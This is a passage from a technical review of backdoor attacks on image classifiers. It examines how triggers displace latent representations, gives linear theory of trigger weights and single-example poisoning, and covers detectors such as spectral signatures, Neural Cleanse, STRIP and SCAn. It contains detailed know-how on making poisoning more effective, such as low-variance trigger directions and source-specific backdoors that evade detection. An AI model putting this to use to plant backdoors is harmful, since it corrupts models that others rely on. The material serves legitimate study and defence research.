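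| Blind | planted through tampered training code | 80.2% | 74.3% | 76.5% | 4.3% |

Without the correction, accuracy on triggered images was at most 5.3%. With the correction applied at the best point in the network, accuracy came within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of 21 combinations of attack, data set and network. The paper's text gives this as over half, but its table shows 10. Many backdoored networks therefore have a point where the trigger shifts representations nearly uniformly.

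The early successes are weak evidence of what the network learned. Convolution is linear, so a fixed pixel pattern is still a nearly fixed addition after the first convolution, and subtracting the average removes it. Input-Aware is more informative because its patterns differ between images. Subtracting the average displacement is useless there until the last block, where it restores 88.1%, so by then the network has converted many different patterns into a similar shift.

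For the other attacks, the displacement varies considerably from image to image by the last block, the point closest to the latent representation. Applying the correction there leaves about half of the triggered images misclassified for Blended and more than 60% for FTrojan. A single vector therefore describes the effect of these triggers poorly just before the output, even though the attacks succeed on over 99% of images.

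The 4.3% accuracy for Blind is close to what would result if all triggered inputs were mapped to one point. Subtracting the average displacement would then move every image to the average clean representation, and the network would give them all the same answer. Ahlers and colleagues observed in a related experiment that the average clean representation for Blind falls in the target class, so the accuracy would be 0%. But long displacements that differ between images could also produce a low accuracy.

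Two other recent papers assume a common displacement more than they test it. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) uses the trigger-activated change, the change in each neuron's activation when the trigger is added. In the latent representation, the vector of these changes is the trigger displacement. The paper averages this vector over images because the same trigger tends to activate similar neurons. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines a backdoor direction as the difference between the average triggered and average clean representations. It says the individual displacements should point largely the same way whenever the attack succeeds, but does not report how the angles between them are distributed.

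### How large the displacement is

The 2025 paper on trigger-activated change looks for the smallest shift s that moves every available image into a given class k. For each image i and each rival class j, the shift must satisfy

(w(k) − w(j)) · (s + h(i)) ≥ 0

This is the label-flip condition for all images at once, without the constants c. Ten classes and 2,500 images give 22,500 such inequalities, but only nine matter, one for each rival class, because if the inequality holds for the hardest image, it holds for all the others.

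The experiments covered six attacks with a poisoning rate of 10%. For each class, the paper reports how many standard deviations the length of the smallest shift is from the average over classes. On CIFAR-10, the target class scored between −2.35 and −2.92, and the next-lowest class between −0.14 and −0.55. In a clean model, the lowest score was −1.48. The target class is clearly easier to reach than the others, but the scores do not measure how much easier. With ten classes, no score can be below −3, and if the other classes' shifts were nearly equal in length, the target class would score almost −3 whether its shift was half as long as theirs or a tenth as long.

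These lengths measure how far the trigger needs to move the representation, while the strong-signal explanation concerns how far it actually does. The smallest sufficient shift brings the hardest image just to the boundary, with no excess. The paper argues that the actual shift must also be small because attackers keep their triggers inconspicuous. That does not follow, since a network can turn a small change in pixels into a large change in its representation, which is the amplification claim.

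A plot in the paper shows that the average displacement and the computed shift are strongly correlated across neurons. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the real displacement could be several times as long as the computed shift. Training models to ignore the computed shift reduced the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 2.4%. This is weaker evidence of a match than it seems, because the rate still fell to 4.7% when the training used the shift for a randomly chosen class at each step, although that class was sometimes the target class.

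*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* has the most direct evidence on whether a trigger moves a representation further than it needs to to change the prediction. The experiment used a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor and moved the latent representations of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images in increments along the backdoor direction. A full step for each image was the distance the trigger moved that image's representation. The average probability of the target class was about 7% at the start, about 90% after 0.6 of a full step and nearly 100% after the full step.

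An average of 90% means that at least 80 of the 100 images had a target probability of at least one half after 0.6 of a step. These images reached the target class with at most 60% of the full shift, so the full shift was at least 1.67 times what they needed. The results varied most between 0.3 and 0.7 of a step, and an image that crosses the boundary there has an overshoot between 1.4 and 3.3. This range includes 2, the value expected when a network is equally confident about patched dogs and real birds. It suggests that the trigger signal is comfortably stronger than needed but not obviously excessive.

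The steps in this estimate follow the average direction rather than each image's own displacement, so the real trigger may overshoot by a different amount. The estimate also comes from a network that started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and classified only 79% of clean images correctly.

The same paper multiplied the backdoor direction by the weights of the last layer and found a large positive component for the target class and small components for all other classes. On average, then, the trigger mainly raises the target logit. This doesn't establish that the trigger leaves the evidence for the true class intact and outweighs it, as the strong-signal explanation says, because averaging can hide the removal of that evidence. If the trigger removed 9 points from the logit of each image's true class, for example, each class's logit would fall by only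 1 point when averaged over nine equally common source classes.

Distances measured in pixels give a different result from distances measured in the latent representation. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* also changed the pixels of clean images in small steps until the backdoored network gave any wrong answer. That answer was rarely the target class, and for a ResNet-18 with a WaNet backdoor it was the target class in only 1.03% of cases. The paper concludes that the region where the backdoor operates is not near most inputs. The 2025 paper found the target class unusually easy to reach, but it searched for one latent shift that works for all images. The nearest wrong class for a single image can be a different one. Small pixel changes may also not produce the same latent shift as the trigger.

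None of these three papers compares the displacement with the distance between the average representations of two ordinary classes, such as dogs and birds, so the displacement's relative size is still unknown. The gaps estimated from the spectral signatures are the closest substitute, but they compare poisoned images with the spread inside one class.

### From a large displacement to a separate cluster

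Even a complete set of measurements would leave the cause of the cluster open. The vector from the real birds to the patched dogs has two parts:

gap = (average dog − average bird) + average displacement

Part of the gap between the patched dogs and the birds exists without any trigger signal. If the network ignored the patch, the patched dogs would stay among the ordinary dogs and so form a separate cluster within the images labelled "bird". Moving them towards the birds reduces the gap at first, while moving them in another direction increases it, so the direction of the movement matters as much as its length.

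In the earlier toy model, the average dog and average bird are 6 apart, and the average dog needs a shift of 3. The table adds two cases to the three from before.

| Effect of the trigger | Length of displacement | Length relative to class distance | Overshoot | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the backdoor fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Same effect as the features of a bird | 6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.33 |
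| Small shift with a large weight | 2 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 0.79 |
| All triggered inputs on one point | 5.8 | 0.97 | 2.7 | 0.89 |
| Large trigger value added | 12 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.90 |

Neither the length of the displacement nor the overshoot predicts the separation in this model. A displacement of about 6 can produce either a clear cluster or none. The failed backdoor and the small shift have almost the same silhouette score, although one has no overshoot and the other has an overshoot of 3.3.

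Dominance can create a gap directly when triggered images have a larger margin than genuine members of the target class. The margin of a patched dog or a real bird depends on its position along w(bird) − w(dog). If "bird" leads "dog" by 8 for both, they coincide in this direction, and whatever separates them must lie in other directions. If the lead is 20 for the patched dogs, they lie beyond the birds, and the extra 12 contributes to the gap. An experimenter could check this by comparing the margins of the two groups. Equal margins would count against excess strength as the cause of the cluster, even with an overshoot of 2.

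Larger margins for the triggered images would support the strong-signal explanation but would not prove it, because a rule learned independently of the main task could also map triggered inputs to a distant point with a high target logit. The results of the 18 spectral-signature experiments are also ambiguous. Better-learned triggers were easier to detect, but they may have been more visible or easier to learn as a separate rule.

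## Whether a stronger trigger in training produces a stronger learned signal

An attacker can strengthen a trigger by making the patch larger or brighter, but the model does not necessarily learn a stronger signal. In a linear model, the trigger shifts the score by its size in the input times the weight the model gives it, and the strong-signal explanation is about this shift. If the attacker enlarges the patch and training reduces the weight in proportion, the shift stays the same. For example, a patch of size 2 with a weight of 3 shifts the score by 6, and so does a patch of size 12 with a weight of 0.5.

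### A linear model with one trigger direction

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* calculates how the weight depends on the trigger's size in a setting simple enough to solve. There are two classes, say dogs with the label −1 and birds with the label +1. Bird inputs are normally distributed with mean μ and dog inputs with mean −μ, and both have covariance matrix Σ. The attacker picks dogs that make up a fraction φ of the whole training set, adds αv to each, and changes their labels to +1. The unit vector v is the trigger's direction, and α is the trigger's size.

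The model has a weight vector θ and classifies an input x as "bird" if the score θ · x is positive. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² on large weights. The number of dimensions p and the number of examples n grow together at a fixed ratio, which suits images better than the textbook assumption that examples far outnumber dimensions. An earlier paper, *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025), studied how the weights of a linear regression align with the poison, but its theory does not cover deep networks either.

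Two numbers describe the trained model. The trigger weight, h_v = v · θ, is how much the score rises when the input moves by 1 in the trigger's direction. The main-task alignment, h_μ = μ · θ, is the average score of a clean bird, and the average for a clean dog is −h_μ.

With the squared loss, which asks for a score of exactly +1 or −1, the trigger weight is to leading order

h_v(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

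where

A = τφ g_vv (1 + 2τ(1 − φ) g_μμ)

B = 1 + τ g_μμ

C = τφ g_vv (1 + τ(1 − φ) g_μμ)

The quantity g_μμ = μᵀ(λI + τΣ)⁻¹μ measures how far apart the classes are relative to the penalty and the spread of the data, and g_vv is the same expression with v in place of μ. τ lies between 0 and 1 and corrects for the limited amount of data. It approaches 1 when examples far outnumber dimensions, and it does not depend on the trigger. The formula assumes that v is nearly perpendicular to μ and remains so when multiplied by powers of Σ. Almost every random direction in a high-dimensional space meets this condition.

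### Why the weight peaks

The numerator grows with α and the denominator with α², so the weight first rises and then falls. The reason is easier to see without the main task. Suppose the trigger coordinate has variance s² in all examples, and the attacker adds α to it in a share φ of them, all labelled +1. Least squares with τ = 1 then gives a weight of

φα / (λ + s² + φα²)

The numerator is the average product of the coordinate and the label, and the denominator is the coordinate's mean square plus the penalty. When α is small, enlarging the trigger makes the coordinate a better predictor and raises the weight. When α is large, a small weight brings the poisoned inputs to a score of 1, and a larger weight would push them past it.

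For example, let τg_μμ = τg_vv = 1 and φ = 0.05. Then A = 0.145, B = 2 and C = 0.0975.

| Trigger size α | Trigger weight h_v | Shift αh_v | Average score of a clean bird | Average score of a poisoned dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.450 | −0.450 |
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.243 | 0.456 | −0.213 |
| 4.5 | 0.164 | 0.739 | 0.468 | 0.270 |
| 6 | 0.158 | 0.947 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 1.234 | 0.481 | 0.753 |
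| 20 | 0.071 | 1.415 | 0.485 | 0.929 |
| limit | 0 | 1.487 | 0.487 | 1.000 |

The weight peaks at 0.164, when α = √(B/C), or about 4.5. The paper concentrates on this weight, but the shift is the weight multiplied by α, and it never falls as α grows. It levels off at A/C, about 1.49, which is exactly the amount needed to move an average dog's score from −0.487 to the required +1.

Overshoot, the achieved shift divided by the needed shift, reaches 2 at α = 6, where poisoned dogs score as high as real birds. As α grows further, overshoot approaches about 3, and poisoned dogs' scores approach twice those of real birds. In a network, scores this far above those of real birds would suggest an excessive signal. Here they occur even though the weight is shrinking, because a large trigger is easier to fit than the difference between dogs and birds.

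Adding more poisoned inputs increases the learned weight mainly when the trigger is small. At trigger size α = 2, raising the poisoned fraction φ from 0.05 to 0.2 increases the weight from 0.121 to 0.302. At α = 20, the weight stays at about 0.071, but the additional mislabelled dogs still harm the main task, reducing its alignment from 0.485 to 0.442.

The squared loss penalises scores above 1, but the cross-entropy loss used in most classifiers does not. For the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with two classes, the paper proves that the trigger weight still peaks at a finite α and then shrinks at least as fast as log(α)/α. The shift therefore grows at most in proportion to log α, so raising α from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the bound on it.

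### A fixed trigger at test time

The attack in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* backfires because the size of the test trigger, α_test, stays fixed while the training trigger grows. Such a limit is realistic when the trigger is, for example, a sticker that has to fit on a stop sign. The attack success rate is then

Φ((α_test h_v − h_μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Take a test trigger of size 5 in the worked example. If the training trigger had size 4.5, the shift is 0.82, enough to turn an average dog with a score of −0.47 into a bird. If the training trigger had size 20, the shift is only 0.35, and the average dog stays a dog. An attacker who could also use size 20 at test time would get a shift of 1.41.

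*Checkerboard* (2026), an attack that leaves the labels correct, succeeded more often in the tested range when either the training trigger or the test trigger was stronger. This is compatible with the tested trigger sizes being below the peak.

### The effect on the main task

A poisoned dog with α = 0 has a wrong label but no trigger. In the worked example, the main-task alignment is 0.5 without poisoning, and these wrong labels reduce it to 0.45. As the trigger grows, the model can fit the wrong labels through the trigger weight, and the alignment recovers to 0.487. Poisoning with a stronger trigger therefore does less damage to the main task.

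For the logistic loss and similar losses, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* proves a stronger result in the limit where examples far outnumber dimensions. As the trigger strength α grows, the learned weights converge to those that training without the poisoned inputs would produce. The proof starts from this clean model and adds a weight of 1/√α in the trigger's direction. With α = 10,000, the added weight is only 0.01 but shifts the score of every poisoned input by 100. This nearly eliminates the loss on the poisoned inputs and hardly changes the clean model. Since the clean model is already the best for the remaining data, the optimum has to approach it.

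Alignment can increase without improving accuracy. For example, doubling all the weights doubles the alignment but changes no predictions. Clean accuracy is Φ(h_μ/σ), and σ normally grows with h_μ, but more slowly if some of the variation in the scores is noise from having too few examples. In the paper's calculation from the means and covariances of two CIFAR-10 classes, 79.9% of the variance comes from the main-task signal, 19.7% from this noise and less than 0.5% from the trigger. With these shares and constant noise, a 5% rise in alignment increases h_μ/σ by only about 1%, so clean accuracy should improve only slightly.

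### Tests on photographs

The paper tested the theory on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars, with about 9,600 training images of 3,072 pixel values each. The poisoned images were aeroplanes labelled as cars, at a poisoning rate of 5%. The trigger brightened a 2×2 patch in the top left corner equally in all three colour channels. The paper used 20 trigger strengths between 0 and 1.5 in training. A strength of 1.5 raises each of the 12 affected values by about 110 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The test trigger had a strength of 0.5, or about 37 on that scale.

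In logistic regression, clean accuracy rose steadily with the size of the training trigger, while the attack success rate peaked and then declined. Artificial data with the same means and covariances as the photographs gave closely matching curves, so the theory's normal distributions adequately approximate real images here. A ResNet-18 trained for 50 epochs showed the same two patterns. The results of both experiments are averages over 25 runs.

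The ResNet-18 result supports the mechanism less strongly than the pattern. In a linear model, halving the trigger halves the shift in the scores. A deep network can learn to respond only to patches about as bright as those in training. The attack would then fail with a dimmer test patch even if the signal for the full patch had become stronger. The paper also varied the size of the test trigger, but it reports attack success rates for the network, not how far the trigger moves the scores.

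### Directions in which clean data hardly vary

The trigger's direction affects the formula only through g_vv, which is largest in the direction where the data vary least. There it equals 1/(λ + τs²), where s² is the variance in that direction. A small trigger stands out there because clean inputs rarely have a similar value, so the model can give it a large weight without adding much noise to its other scores.

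If a different direction makes g_vv four times as large in the worked example, the peak moves from a trigger size of 4.5 to 2.3, and the weight at the peak doubles to 0.328. A favourable direction lets a smaller trigger produce the same shift, but it doesn't raise the limit that the shift approaches for very large triggers, because g_vv cancels in A/C.

The paper's ResNet-18 experiment used 20 directions spread over the whole range of variances, each as a trigger of size 0.5 in both training and testing. The attack was most successful in the low-variance directions. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so a uniformly bright patch lies in a fairly high-variance direction, while a fine alternating pattern of the same size lies in a low-variance one. A trigger's size alone is therefore a poor predictor of how easily a model can learn it.

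### Equal triggers in training and testing

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* concludes that larger triggers always make an attack more successful. This is consistent with the peak because the paper's attacker uses the same trigger in training and at test time. The comparison is therefore between shifts rather than weights, and in the worked example the shifts never decrease.

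Its theory covers any learning method that predicts probabilities well when given enough data. The attacker picks each training example with probability ρ, whatever its class, adds the trigger and assigns the target label. Let e be the trained model's average error in predicting probabilities on new data from this poisoned mixture. Let q be the probability that a clean input deviates from its class mean, in the trigger's direction, by at least a quarter of the trigger's length (for whichever class this is more likely). If absolute differences measure the error and the trigger is long enough or perpendicular to the difference between the class means, then

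error on clean inputs ≤ (e + q) / (1 − ρ)

error on triggered inputs ≤ (e + q) / ρ

The poisoning rate, the trigger and the distribution of the clean data determine these bounds. With ρ = 0.05, the sum e + q is multiplied by 20 in the bound for triggered inputs but by only 1.05 in the bound for clean ones. Here q measures how often clean inputs resemble triggered ones. If the clean data are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in the trigger's direction, a trigger of length 12 gives q = 0.0027. If the standard deviation is 0.5, a trigger of length 6 gives the same q.

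The paper counts an attack as successful if the errors on clean and triggered inputs both stay within a constant factor of a clean model's error as n grows. If the data are normally distributed and the trigger points in the best direction, its length must grow in proportion to √(ln n), because a clean model keeps improving with more data and q has to shrink just as fast. Going from a thousand to a million examples lengthens the required trigger by only 41%. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, q is zero there and a trigger of any length works. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, object that the constant factor could be very large, so an attack may meet this definition and still fail on many triggered inputs.

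The experiments in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* agree with the theory but do not rule out other explanations. In a simulation with two-dimensional data, the trigger worked best at right angles to the line between the class means. That was also the direction of lowest variance, so either property could explain the result.

The paper also reports results for ResNets trained with a square patch at a poisoning rate of 5%. When the patch's pixel value rose from 1 to 30 out of 255, accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images, counting the target class as correct, rose from 51% to 99%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 82% to 93%, in line with the result that stronger training triggers interfere less with the main task. But pixel value is a doubtful measure of how much the trigger changes a CIFAR-10 image, because the patch replaced the original pixels, and a nearly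 black square with value 1 differs more from most photographs than a slightly lighter one with value 30. The measure makes more sense on MNIST, which has handwritten digits on a black background, and accuracy on triggered images there rose from 72% to 99%.

In a further comparison, a warping attack and the two adaptive attacks of Qi and colleagues changed low-variance dimensions more than BadNets did. The measure divides each change by the standard deviation of its dimension, so equal absolute changes produce larger values in low-variance dimensions. The rise in values towards low variance is therefore weak evidence, though the difference from BadNets could still be real.

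### A single poisoned example

The statistical theory assumes a fixed poisoning rate, so it does not cover rates that shrink towards zero. Peinemann and colleagues prove that one poisoned example can be enough to implant a backdoor. Their attacker knows general facts, such as how many training examples there are, how long they can be and how the victim trains the model, but not the individual examples. The poisoned example consists of the trigger alone, and at test time the attacker adds an enlarged copy of it to the input.

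The simplest case is a linear classifier and a direction that the clean data never use, such as a pixel that is always black. Training minimises ½‖θ‖² + c Σ max(0, 1 − yθ · x), where the sum runs over all training examples and c sets the importance of fitting them. Only the poisoned example has a component in the unused direction. If α is its size and w the trigger weight, this part of the problem is to minimise

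½w² + c · max(0, 1 − αw)

The solution is w = cα up to a size of 1/√c, and w = 1/α above it. Peinemann and colleagues give the same threshold, 1/√c, for a guaranteed backdoor. With c = 1, the weight rises to 1 at size 1, then falls to 0.5 at size 2 and 0.1 at size 10. The shift αw stays at 1 as the weight falls. The weight therefore also peaks with a single poisoned example, for the same reason as before.

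Peinemann and colleagues also prove that the poisoned classifier and a clean one then give identical answers on clean data. The penalty and the loss split into one part for the clean data and one for the trigger, and training solves the two separately. They checked this on real data sets by adding a coordinate that was zero in every clean example. On 100 test examples, the two models' predictions matched to two decimal places.

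This independence is exact only if the poisoned example contains nothing but the trigger. In this kind of classifier, the weight vector is a sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label and by a coefficient between 0 and c. A patched dog with coefficient a adds aα to the trigger weight and a times the dog's features to the main-task weights. Suppose the dog's features have length 1 and its score must rise from −1 to +1. If the other coefficients stay the same, a is about 2/(α² + 1), which is 0.4 for a trigger of size 2 and 0.02 for one of size 10. With a large trigger, even a realistic poisoned input therefore comes close to the independence in the theorem.

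If the clean data do use the trigger's direction, the guarantee needs a much longer poisoned example. Let R be the greatest length of a clean example and t an upper limit on the cosine of the angle between the trigger and any clean example, ignoring its sign. The length must exceed

½(ntR + √(n²t²R² + 4/c))

For n = 1,000, R = 1, t = 0.1 and c = 1, the bound is about 100, compared with 1 for an unused direction. The bound covers the case where all clean examples counteract the poison at once, and much shorter poisoned examples were enough in practice. On CIFAR-10, divided into vehicles and animals, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image, but the test trigger had to be about four times that length.

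A further theorem covers networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. It requires wide layers, no constant terms and weights that stay fairly close to their random starting values. Without constant terms, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The network therefore gives the same answer for an image plus 100 times the poisoned example as for the poisoned example plus one hundredth of the image. The test trigger determines the answer because it is so large that the image has little effect.

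This is literally an overriding signal, but the attacker sets its strength at test time. The theorem about identical answers covers only linear models, so Peinemann and colleagues have not shown that a ReLU network splits into a clean part and a trigger part.

### Independent learning and a shared score

The linear results support the claim that a model can learn a trigger almost independently of the main task. If the trigger is large or lies in a direction that clean data hardly use, the main-task weights stay close to those of a clean model. The separate-rule explanation's further conclusion, that the model decides by the trigger alone, does not follow, because a linear model always adds the trigger's shift to the score for the content. With the same trigger, a clear picture of a dog still gets a lower bird score than an ambiguous picture, even if training fitted the trigger weights and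 the main-task weights completely separately.

The results also show that a trigger can be conspicuous without dominating the model, because a conspicuous patch can have a small weight. An invisible pattern can have a large weight if it lies in a low-variance direction. The logistic loss still supports part of the strong-signal explanation. Under the conditions of the convergence proof, the loss on poisoned inputs goes to zero as the trigger grows, which requires their margins to grow without limit. Clean inputs keep finite margins, so the margins of triggered inputs eventually exceed those of real members of the target class by any chosen amount.

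A linear model has no latent representation, so none of this shows how clusters form. The attacker fixes the distance between the average poisoned dog and the average bird before training begins. When the trigger is perpendicular to μ, that distance is √(α² + 4‖μ‖²). In the worked example, increasing α from 4.5 to 20 increases the distance but reduces the learned weight by more than half.

The theory could describe the last layer of a deep network if α stood for the length of the trigger displacement. But the theory takes α as given, whereas training a deep network sets the length of the displacement together with the weights. The linear results do not determine whether training will favour a long displacement with small weights or a short one with large weights.

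## Whether the model still uses the rest of the image

A linear model always adds the trigger's contribution to the score from the rest of the image. A deep network could instead stop using the rest of the image once it detects the trigger. The patch would then switch the prediction to "bird" equally easily whether the image showed a lorry or a dog, and whether it was clear or blurred.

### Poisoned inputs from one class or from several

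Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, examined how far a trigger learned on a few classes carries over to the others. They used GTSRB, a traffic-sign data set with 43 classes. They pasted a box-shaped trigger on 200 images from each source class, changed the labels to class 0, and varied the number of source classes from one to ten. As a control, they kept one source class and increased only the number of its poisoned images. The table gives the share of triggered images that the model assigned to the target class, averaged over five repetitions.

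| Source classes | Poisoned inputs | Triggered images from the source classes | Triggered images from all classes | Trigger on images of no class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 99.6% | 54.6% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 400 | 99.4% | 69.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 99.1% | 83.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 99.4% | 95.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 400 | 99.4% | 56.7% | 99.1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 99.6% | 67.1% | 100% |

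With 200 poisoned inputs from one class, or 0.5% of the training data, the trigger worked on nearly every image of that class but on only 54.6% of images overall. If the model relied only on the trigger, the two rates should be nearly equal. If all 43 classes were equally common, the source class would contribute only about 2 points to the 54.6%, and the trigger would have failed on about 46% of the triggered images from other classes.

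A trigger signal that competes with the rest of the image can explain this. Suppose a patch learned only on dogs raises the bird logit by 4 and lowers the dog logit by 9. A dog image with logits of 6 for "dog" and 1 for "bird" is then classified as a bird (bird 5, dog −3). A clear lorry with 6 for "lorry" and 0 for "bird" is still classified as a lorry, because the bird logit only reaches 4. A blurred lorry with 3 for "lorry" and 0 for "bird" is classified as a bird. Training never required the patch to raise the bird logit above that of a clear lorry, because the patch appeared only on dogs.

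The same account explains why the variety of source classes matters more than the number of images. To fit poisoned lorries, the model would have to raise the bird logit by more than 6, which would be enough for the trigger to work on most other classes too. Extra poisoned dogs would not require a larger increase, because the model already fits them. In the experiment, 2,000 poisoned inputs from one class raised the overall rate to 67.1%, while 2,000 from ten classes raised it to 95.8%. If the classes were equally common, the trigger with ten source classes worked on about 95% of images from the 33 classes that never carried it in training.

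But a rule that combines the trigger with some features of the source class would also fail to move many images to the target class. Under such a rule, those images should be the ones least like the source class, whereas if the trigger competes with the content, they should be the ones with the largest clean margins. Tang and colleagues report only the rates, so their results cannot distinguish the two explanations. They also don't report whether these images kept their true class or received another wrong one.

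### The trigger on images of no class

The last column of the table shows results for random images that belong to none of the 43 classes, with the trigger inserted. The models assigned the target label to at least 98.7% of them, even models whose poisoned inputs all came from one class. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model identifies the trigger separately from the object and uses it as an alternative channel to the target class.

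Both explanations predict this result. The table also doesn't report how often the model gives random images the target label when the trigger is absent, which would be a useful control.

In the same models, the trigger worked on 98.7% of random images without a traffic sign but on 54.6% of images with one, so the sign itself seems to counteract the trigger. The random images were unfamiliar too, which makes it less likely that the trigger failed on the other classes because the network couldn't recognise the box in unfamiliar surroundings. When the poisoned training images came from ten source classes, the gap shrank to about 4 percentage points. A network trained on such varied images behaves almost as if it ignored the rest of the image. It may actually ignore it, or the trigger may now outweigh nearly everything else.

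### Overlap between source classes

Tang and colleagues also projected the latent representations onto their first two principal components, the two perpendicular directions in which the data vary most. In a clean model, genuine images of class 0 and triggered images of classes 3 and 5 were easy to tell apart. In the backdoored model, the triggered images of classes 3 and 5 largely overlapped, but both remained apart from the genuine images of class 0. Tang and colleagues conclude that the trigger mainly determines a triggered image's representation.

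This would be expected if the network mapped all triggered inputs to nearly the same point, but two components are too few to show that it does. Suppose 80% of the images under the target label are genuine, 10% are triggered images from one source class, and 10% are triggered images from another. The triggered images lie 10 units from the genuine ones along one axis, which contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × 10² = 16 to the variance. The two source classes lie 4 units apart along a second axis, which contributes only 0.2 × 2² = 0.8. If the spread within each group adds 1, the variance along the second axis is 1.8. If the variance across all images along a third axis, such as brightness, is 2, the plot would show the third axis instead of the second. The two source classes would then overlap in the plot, although they are 4 standard deviations apart in the full space.

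The choice of classes may also have contributed to the overlap. In the usual GTSRB numbering, classes 3 and 5 are the 60 and 80 km/h speed limit signs, which differ by a single digit. Triggered images of a speed limit sign and a stop sign might overlap less.

### Restoring the true class

In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) got a backdoored model to classify most triggered images as their original class again, without changing the trained weights. They observed that a trigger changes the activations of different inputs in a similar direction. For each neuron, they compared the distribution of activations on clean images with the distribution on the same images carrying an estimate of the trigger. They then shifted, rescaled and clipped the activations until the two distributions matched. This correction could not have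 restored the original class if the trigger had erased the image's content.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 1,000 clean images to fit the correction and covered triggers made with patches, single pixels, faint patterns, warping and blended pictures. The attacks that send every class to one target class are the informative ones, because the same correction applies to images from all nine source classes. The correction therefore cannot itself supply a particular image's true class, so that information must have survived somewhere in the network.

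It is less clear where the content survived, because the correction acts on all the internal layers. If it cancels the trigger's effect early on, the later layers receive nearly normal activations and process the dog as a dog. The uncorrected network could still lose the content before its last layer. Ahlers and colleagues provide more specific evidence because they subtracted an average displacement at one point at a time. For six of seven attacks, subtracting it after the last block restored between 39% and 88% of triggered CIFAR-10 images to their true class, compared with about 10% for guessing. For those six attacks, the representation just before the output evidently still contained much of the content.

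Li and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified case. There are two classes with normally distributed inputs, and the trigger adds a vector e to the average input of the source class. The network has one hidden layer with batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored mean m from each neuron's input and divides by a stored standard deviation. If the trigger leaves the spread of the inputs unchanged, the full correction for a neuron with weights w replaces m with

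m + w · e

This correction subtracts exactly what the trigger added. The theorem states that the share of triggered inputs returned to the source class rises steadily as the correction goes from none to full. It assumes that the classifier misclassifies less than half of each class, that the attack succeeds more than half the time, and that triggered inputs vary no more than clean ones.

The theorem cannot show that real networks keep the image content, because the simplified network is designed to keep it. Its hidden layer is linear, so the trigger can only add to the content. With only two classes, every triggered input also has the same source class, so restoring that class requires no information about the individual image.

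### Backdoors that work on one source class

The training data for a source-specific backdoor also include triggered images from other classes with their true labels, so the model's answer has to depend on both the trigger and the rest of the image. In Tang and colleagues' traffic-sign experiments, such backdoors worked on 96% to 98% of triggered images from the source class. The models also misclassified 4.7% to 12.1% of triggered images from other classes, and made fewer of these errors when the training data contained more correctly labelled examples.

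The poor performance of two detectors that rely on a dominant trigger shows how much the rest of the image matters in these models. Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign all images to that class, and flags a class if its pattern is unusually small. Across 1,376 models with source-specific backdoors, it flagged 6.5% of the target classes and 5.4% of the other classes, so it hardly distinguished them. STRIP overlays an input with various clean images and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. Tang and colleagues gave it an advantage by overlaying only images from the source class, which should keep the backdoor active. To catch 95% of triggered traffic signs, it still falsely flagged 54.2% of normal ones. They attribute this to the overlay destroying some of the features that identify the source class.

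The trigger therefore doesn't override all semantic features in these models. But the models may still just add the trigger's effect to that of the rest of the image, as in the example above, where the patch lowers the dog logit by 9 and raises the bird logit by 4.

Tang and colleagues found that the latent representations changed as well. With an ordinary backdoor, the poisoned inputs and the genuine members of the target class formed separate groups in the first two principal components, but with a source-specific backdoor they mixed together. The addition of a trigger signal could also explain this, though no experiment has tested that explanation. A shift that lowers the dog logit and raises the bird logit resembles the ordinary difference between a dog and a bird, so it could move dog images with the trigger towards the real bird images. An ordinary backdoor's trigger has to work on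 every class, so it cannot rely on any one such difference.

Mingling in two components does not mean that the groups coincide. SCAn, a detector that Tang and colleagues built for source-specific backdoors, treats each representation r as a sum

r = μ + ε

where μ is a fixed vector for the class, its identity, and ε is variation that all classes share, such as lighting or pose. A clean class has one identity. A poisoned target class has two, μ₁ for the genuine images and μ₂ for the poisoned ones. SCAn looks for them along the direction

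S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

where S is the covariance of the shared variation, which it estimates from clean images. Multiplying by the inverse of S gives more weight to directions in which images of one class hardly differ. A small gap in such a direction can separate the groups well, although a plot of the directions with the greatest variance would miss it.

SCAn also assumes that poisoned inputs vary as much around their identity as genuine images do around theirs. That would be false if the network mapped all triggered inputs to a single point. SCAn's success is only weak evidence that the network doesn't do this, because a detector can work even when one of its assumptions is false.

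Qi and colleagues later found that the poisoned inputs of a source-specific backdoor still form a visible cluster on CIFAR-10 when training includes standard data augmentation (random flips and crops). The attack's silhouette score was between those of BadNet and Blend, and SCAn removed all of its poisoned inputs along with 4.9% of the clean images. Augmentation may not explain the difference from the earlier result, because the two studies also used different data, networks and plotting methods.

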